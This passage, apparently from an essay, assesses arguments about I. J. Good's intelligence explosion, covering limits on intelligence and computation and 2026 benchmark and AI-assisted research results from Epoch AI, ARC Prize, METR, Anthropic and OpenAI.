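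Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but pointed out that how much it needs is a separate question. A machine might learn to control an octopus's body in three days. People have learned to drive cars and walk on the Moon, although their ancestors did neither. He also thought that differences between people were a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have much the same design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. Someone who had studied only chimpanzees could have used the same reasoning to conclude that no animal would ever build a rocket, because even the cleverest chimpanzee never had.

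Chollet also said that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and other people, so only a whole civilisation can create superhuman machines. A single machine would then be no better than a single person at designing its successor. The objection is weak because large groups do not always beat individuals by a wide margin. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from strong young players. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go in three days, without studying any human games, and surpassed what people had learned over many centuries. Designing machines is a much less self-contained problem than playing a board game, so neither example proves that a single machine could outperform large groups at it.

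### LeCun's denial of general intelligence

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that general intelligence does not exist, even in people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that people think their intelligence is general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. People evolved to be good at what mattered for survival. Even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer.

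Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had replied to LeCun on social media that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. He meant that a brain, like a Turing machine, could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

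The arithmetic supports them. If somebody sees 100 binary digits and must answer yes or no, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. If the answers follow no pattern, a complete list of them would take about 10³⁰ bits, far more than any brain could store. No machine of ordinary size could store the list either, so Hassabis and LeCun disagree mostly about what "general" should mean, and Good did not use the word in his definition.

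Goldfeder and colleagues reject general intelligence as a goal and propose superhuman adaptable intelligence instead. A system would have this if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they cannot do. This is very close to Good's definition, although "exceed" is weaker than "far surpass". They doubt that one system could fold both proteins and laundry as well as specialist systems could, but they do not say that it would do either worse than a person. Their chess example even supports Good's idea, because it shows that the best human performance can be far from the limit of what is possible.

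### What it would mean for intelligence to explode

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguished an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed. If engineers made a simulated society and its surroundings run a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would be no cleverer, and they would notice no change unless they could look outside, where everything would seem to have slowed down. If only the inhabitants ran faster, they would have more time to think about each event and should make better decisions, though there might be a limit to what they could work out from the same information.

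Hutter measured intelligence itself using a definition he had developed with the computer scientist Shane Legg. It defines intelligence as the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) puts it. An agent gets a score for how well it does in each environment that a computer could simulate, and simpler environments count for more. An environment's weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so one with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The weighted scores add up to a total between 0 and 1.

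This measure gives the single scale that Kelly said was missing. It also avoids the tie in the no-free-lunch theorem, because it gives orderly environments more weight than noise. A critic can still object that the weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. An agent could also score high overall while being worse than people at something they care about, such as telling jokes, so a high score would not be enough to meet Good's definition.

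An ideal agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score on this scale, although no real computer could run it. Hutter observed that such a bound seems at first to rule out an intelligence explosion. It would if the world consisted entirely of noughts and crosses, because perfect play is easy to learn. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by following every line of play to the end takes far too much computation, so programs can keep improving for a long time without reaching it.

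Whether improvement looks explosive also depends on the scale. Suppose three successive machines score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 out of 1. Their progress seems to level off. If we instead measure each machine by 1 divided by its distance from a perfect score, the same results become 10, 100 and 1,000. Hutter thought the original scale was more natural for chess, but noted that a tiny lead can sometimes decide everything, as in a sprint. He could not rule out that people are already close to the top of the scale in the real world, but he doubted it, and he knew of no good argument that they are close even to the limit of what biology allows.

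### Good's doubt about a ceiling

Good had considered the possibility of a ceiling in 1962. He wrote that people might have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for jobs needing a huge memory and only a little intelligence. Explosive progress in science and the arts would then have to come from specially bred men and women. He added that the ceiling might last only until these geniuses worked on the problem, so he seems to have had in mind a limit on what engineers knew how to build rather than on every possible machine. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, but did not explain how he arrived at those odds. One of the book's editors added a more cautious note that some problems might be so hard that even an excellent machine would make slow progress, and that people might do better at them by drawing on experiences that nobody could translate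 into machine language.

Good also suggested that the difficulty of organising a very large brain might explain why genius is linked to madness, though he preferred simpler explanations, such as the bad treatment many geniuses receive in childhood. Chollet argued similarly in 2017 that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, and mentioned that people with very high IQs are more likely to suffer from certain mental illnesses. Yudkowsky replied that exceptionally clever chimpanzees probably also have more disorders than ordinary ones. Unusual members of a species are more likely to have something go wrong, but this does not show that the species has reached the limit of intelligence.

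Delays in communication are one reason a large brain might be hard to organise. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal needs about a thousandth of a second to travel 10 centimetres through a brain. A radio signal, which Good imagined using, covers 300 kilometres in that time. If the parts of a machine worked at the same speed as neurons, it could be 300 kilometres across without longer delays than a brain has. If they worked a million times faster, it would have to fit within 30 centimetres to keep the delays as short relative to the speed of its parts. Engineers would have to choose between size and speed, but they could go far beyond the brain in either.

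### Physical limits

Hutter cites estimates of the brain's computing power that range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. The brain uses about 20 watts. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A 20-watt computer could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each arithmetic operation required 10,000 erasures, the computer could do 7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 70 to 700 times as many as the brain.

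But a machine need not run on 20 watts. A large power station produces about a billion watts, which would be enough for the computing power of 3.5 billion to 35 billion brains. Engineers might do better with circuits that erase very little information. The ultimate limit is far higher. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations a second, if all its mass were available as energy. Nobody knows how to build such a computer. Hutter concluded that the laws of physics would probably prevent infinite growth, but that computers were still extremely far from those limits.

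Kelly argued that every physical quantity is finite, so intelligence must be too, and asked, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" But even if intelligence has a limit, that limit may be far above the human level. The maximum possible speed, for example, is the speed of light, which is about 25 million times the speed of the best sprinter.

Limits on computation differ from limits on ability, because a great deal more computing may produce only a little more skill. A chess program that checks every possibility can look only about four turns further ahead with a million times as much computation. Walsh (2016) argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a superhuman machine would still be unable to solve some problems well, or even approximately. But people face the same problems, usually with less success, so such a problem counts against Good's definition only if people already do nearly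 as well on it as any machine could.

Chollet later made a similar claim about learning. In a passage quoted on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, he describes intelligence as how efficiently a mind converts experience into knowledge it can use in new situations, and says this efficiency has an upper bound. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder", since an almost spherical ball cannot get much rounder. He says clever people are close to the bound, though not quite at it.

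He is clearly right about some problems. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, an estimate based on 200 tosses will typically be wrong by about three percentage points, and greater intelligence cannot improve on that with the same tosses. Laplace's rule is already about that accurate. It is much less certain whether people are close to the bound on harder problems. Good's definition concerns how well the work is done, so a machine could meet it through speed and memory even if it learned no more efficiently than people do. Chollet expects machines to have these advantages, but says that people can mostly get them from tools. Alex Towell objects in a blog post, *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, that a notebook can store 500 facts but doesn't let its owner think about all of them at once.

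### Slow growth without a ceiling

A ceiling is a level of ability that machines never pass, while a limit on growth affects only how long they take to reach a given level. Machines could improve enormously in a week and still not be ultraintelligent, if they then stopped just above the human level. Machines that ended up far beyond people would meet Good's definition even if they got there by improving slowly for a thousand years, without an explosion.

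Walsh argued mainly against rapid growth. He said he expected machines with superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, though people might have to program much of it themselves, "painfully". His best-known argument is that returns diminish, because researchers make the easy improvements first. Like McDermott before him, he pointed out that if each gain is half the previous one, the total approaches a limit. Roman Yampolskiy defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion against Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), but he too has written that gains become smaller and rarer after an initial period of "low-hanging fruit".

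Even if the gains from one method shrink towards a limit, another method may go further. In 1939 a German pilot flew a propeller aircraft at 755 kilometres an hour, and nobody flew a piston-engined aircraft faster for thirty years. By then jets had gone more than four times as fast. Machines as a whole would face a ceiling only if every method ran out of improvements, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Walsh did not claim to have shown this. He considered it possible that intelligence has some natural limit, and saw no reason to think either that people are near it or that it must be far above them.

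He also distinguished being good at a task from being able to improve one's own intelligence. A program can learn to understand speech without learning how to design a better learning program. This is a fair objection to the expectation that every successful learning program will improve itself. It does not apply to a machine that already meets Good's definition, because people design better learning programs and the machine would by definition far surpass them at it.

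Walsh also argues, adapting a point from Vinge, that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Everitt and colleagues reply that brain emulation weakens this argument, presumably because the mind being sped up would be human.

Progress could still be slow if the problems became harder as quickly as the machines became better. Walsh quotes Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who called this a "complexity brake": the more deeply scientists understand nature, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Part of the difficulty comes from human limits, because every new scientist has to learn from the beginning, whereas engineers can copy learned information from one machine to another. But some delays would affect any researcher. Kelly argues that thinking alone cannot cure cancer, because somebody has to do the experiments. A cleverer investigator may choose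 a better treatment to test, but finding out whether patients are still alive five years after treatment will still take five years.

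## What the machines built so far show

By the end of November 2026 nobody had built a machine that meets Good's definition, so tests of existing machines cannot confirm the existence premise. They can still refute arguments against it that claim no machine will ever do a particular thing, because a single machine that does it is a counterexample. But no list of successes can refute an argument that claims only that every machine must fail at something.

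### Problems that nobody had solved

Samuel held that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put into it. His checkers program was a poor test of this, because people already knew a great deal about checkers. An unsolved problem in mathematics is a better test, because nobody knows the answer and so nobody can have put it into the machine.

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. Early reports that machines had solved them were unreliable. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), a vice president of the AI company OpenAI said its model GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom pointed out that the model had only found solutions that others had already published.

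The research institute Epoch AI has since set a stricter test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, picking those he thought difficult and important. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, $300 worth of computing and 72 hours, with an offline library of papers but no internet.

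Epoch tested five models. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved five of the 68 problems at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, and the successful ones cost at most about $5,400 of that.

One of the five was the first problem in Bloom's catalogue. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that there is no such fraction.

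*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the training data of the tested models ended by June 2026. All the solutions came later, so Astra did not copy its proofs, and its makers did not know them. If Samuel meant that a machine can produce only what its makers already know, he was wrong. He could still say, correctly, that the proofs came from the learning method, data and computing power that OpenAI put in, but that does not limit what a machine can produce.

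These results do not show whether Astra is better or worse at mathematics than people are. Bloom chose problems that people had failed to solve, so the human score was zero from the start. Mathematicians, lately with some help from machines, had already solved the other 565 on his site. Astra's score of 3% may also understate what it can do, because proofs can be much longer in Lean. When an earlier OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

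By 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls earlier results of this kind an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. They do prove that, but it is a much weaker claim than Good's existence premise. In the late-November newsletter *AI #196*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz claims in passing that Levent Alpöge and Claude, a model made by Anthropic, have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If other mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be much stronger evidence, though of what a person and a machine can do together.

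None of this affects Lucas's argument. If Lean is consistent, a model could solve all 68 problems and still be unable to prove Lean's Gödel sentence in Lean. Alexander's theorem also still holds, because it covers only designers who know that their product is truthful, and OpenAI does not know this about Astra. But Lean makes the theorem less important in practice, because anyone can check a Lean proof without trusting the machine that wrote it. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE notes.

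### From mathematics to everything else

Good's machine has to excel at everything, but existing systems are very uneven. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. Yet it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games that members of the public can solve. OpenAI blamed the testing software and said changing two settings tripled the score.

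Each ARC-AGI-3 game begins without instructions. The player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, reports two main scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each came from a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features to preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

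The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%. The higher score seems more relevant for Good's purposes, because he asked what a machine can do, and its memory is part of the machine.

ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With OpenAI's features and at its highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of actions needed.

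Without being told, Astra worked out which objects in a game mattered and what the goal was, and recorded both in a compact notation of its own. This is evidence against Dreyfus, who thought programs depended on a programmer's insight to separate the essential from the inessential.

Astra's result is weaker evidence against Chollet's claim that clever people already learn almost as efficiently as any mind can. The median person is evidently some way from the limit in these games, but a clever person might need far fewer actions. Counting actions also leaves out what Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of training. Good's definition sets a much higher standard than beating the median person.

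ARC Prize declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. The real world is much less orderly, so the result cannot refute Landgrebe and Smith's argument, which concerns complex systems such as conversation. The cost of the test is also relevant to Bowden's argument. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, so it would have had to cover nearly 1,500 games to match that rate, and the test contains far fewer.

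The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) compares machines with people on longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks on which the model should succeed in half its attempts. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the human time.

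A model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. Nearly all the tasks concern software, machine learning or computer security, and METR chose tasks that a computer can mark. Even within these fields, GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

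The measurements also become less precise as models improve, because METR has few tasks that are too hard for the models. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR began warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

In November, METR researchers published a new version of the test, with much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In the title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish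 doubles every 3.6 months.

The models did much worse on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Either failure shows that these models are not ultraintelligent.

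Kelly and Bundy can fairly cite such results as evidence that machine ability does not advance evenly, but the results do not show that the weak areas will stay weak. METR has found similar exponential growth in several fields, starting from very different levels. At one doubling every four months, a field that lagged a thousandfold would reach today's leading level in about three years and four months. This calculation assumes that the lagging field improves at the same rate, which nobody has shown for judgment. Engineers train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and the choice of a good research direction is much harder to check.

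### Machines that help to design machines

Good's argument depends on machines being able to design better machines. Until late 2026, most of the evidence on whether they can came from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also says that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

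Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

A similar test gave much weaker results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already made 82 improvements, which cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models one of the later record-setting entries to improve and let each spend up to $10,000. Two of the better ones, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that human contestants spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain, so $10,000 might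 have bought 4% from them.

The two tests used different models, but the main difference is probably how much room each starting program left for improvement. A program that an ordinary researcher can make four times faster in a day has obvious faults, whereas the volunteers had removed most of the faults from theirs by the later records. This fits Walsh's point that researchers make the easy improvements first, and is a reason not to use the factor of 52 to forecast how much better the next generation of machines will be.

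Claude has also done more open-ended research. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents (copies of the model that can run programs and share findings) to work out how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic says Claude is still well behind people at deciding what is worth doing.

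An outside assessment followed in November from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, by the company's own index of test scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that a faster increase in computing power for training had not caused this. After allowing for other uncertainties, it put the true figure at about 2, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On these figures, Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before even without that help.

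Anthropic's own published estimates of the speed-up were lower than METR's. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 had put it at 1.5 times or more. A later report, on Claude Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it also counted models that Anthropic had not released.

METR had good access, but readers cannot check most of its evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to polls in which employees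 said AI made them up to 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

The acceleration supports part of Good's reasoning, since machines have apparently helped to produce better machines. But people still led the work and used Claude mainly as an assistant. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. This is consistent with the view that a machine cannot design its own superior without people. Bringsjord's argument about classes of machine is also unaffected, because every model involved runs on ordinary computers and belongs to the Turing class.

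An explosion would also need the pace to keep rising. If AI doubled the pace once, Anthropic would do a steady two years' work every year from then on. If the pace doubled every year, Anthropic would do 32 years' work in the fifth year. One year of measurements is hardly enough to distinguish these cases. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident.

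Figures from OpenAI suggest that machines are less useful in real research than their test scores imply. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that seemed finished often contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

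The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while the best models can reportedly do tasks of about 40 hours on METR's new test, at least ten times as long. Part of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than OpenAI's own researchers would. Naam's evidence is a good reason to expect slower progress than the charts suggest, but it is not evidence of a ceiling, since the success rates on OpenAI's real tasks at least doubled in seven months.

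### Sixty years without an explosion

Mohamed El Louadi, a professor of management in Tunis, thinks history has already tested Good's idea. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), written mainly against predictions that superintelligent machines will destroy humanity, he argues that sixty years after Good's paper there had been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. He says that no system had improved itself for long without people, that attempts at self-improvement had levelled off after one or two rounds, and that human researchers had come up with every major advance in design.

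Good's conditional is about ultraintelligent machines, and it remains untested because nobody has built one. The lack of an intelligence explosion so far does count against the dates he predicted. But for most of the sixty years since he wrote, no machine could do useful research on machine design. Believers and sceptics alike should have expected no explosion in those years, so its absence then favours neither side.

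El Louadi expects the reply that machines must first pass some threshold. He answers that performance has improved smoothly as developers used more data and computing power. But smooth improvement does not rule out a threshold, as a nuclear pile shows. Each splitting atom causes a certain average number of others to split, and this number rises smoothly as engineers enlarge the pile. If the average is 0.99, a million splitting atoms dwindle to about 43 after a thousand generations. If it is 1.01, they grow to about 21 billion. Someone who had seen only small piles could have correctly reported that no chain reaction had ever sustained itself.

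His two graphs are weaker evidence than they look. The first compares a smooth line, which he calls the observed trajectory, with the sharp rise an explosion would produce. But he calculated that line from the growth of computing power, using a formula that assumes smooth improvement, so it would have looked smooth even if machines had begun to redesign themselves. The second shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. The maximum score is 100, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached it. He also quotes a review in which McKenzie and colleagues dismiss self-improvement under current methods, but he does not list it in his references.

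El Louadi's data end in 2025, and he concedes that they don't rule out a later acceleration. If METR is right, an acceleration began in October 2025, the month before he finished his paper. His narrower observation still held a year later. METR found that Anthropic's researchers were working faster with Claude's help, but nobody had reported a machine that kept improving its own design without them.
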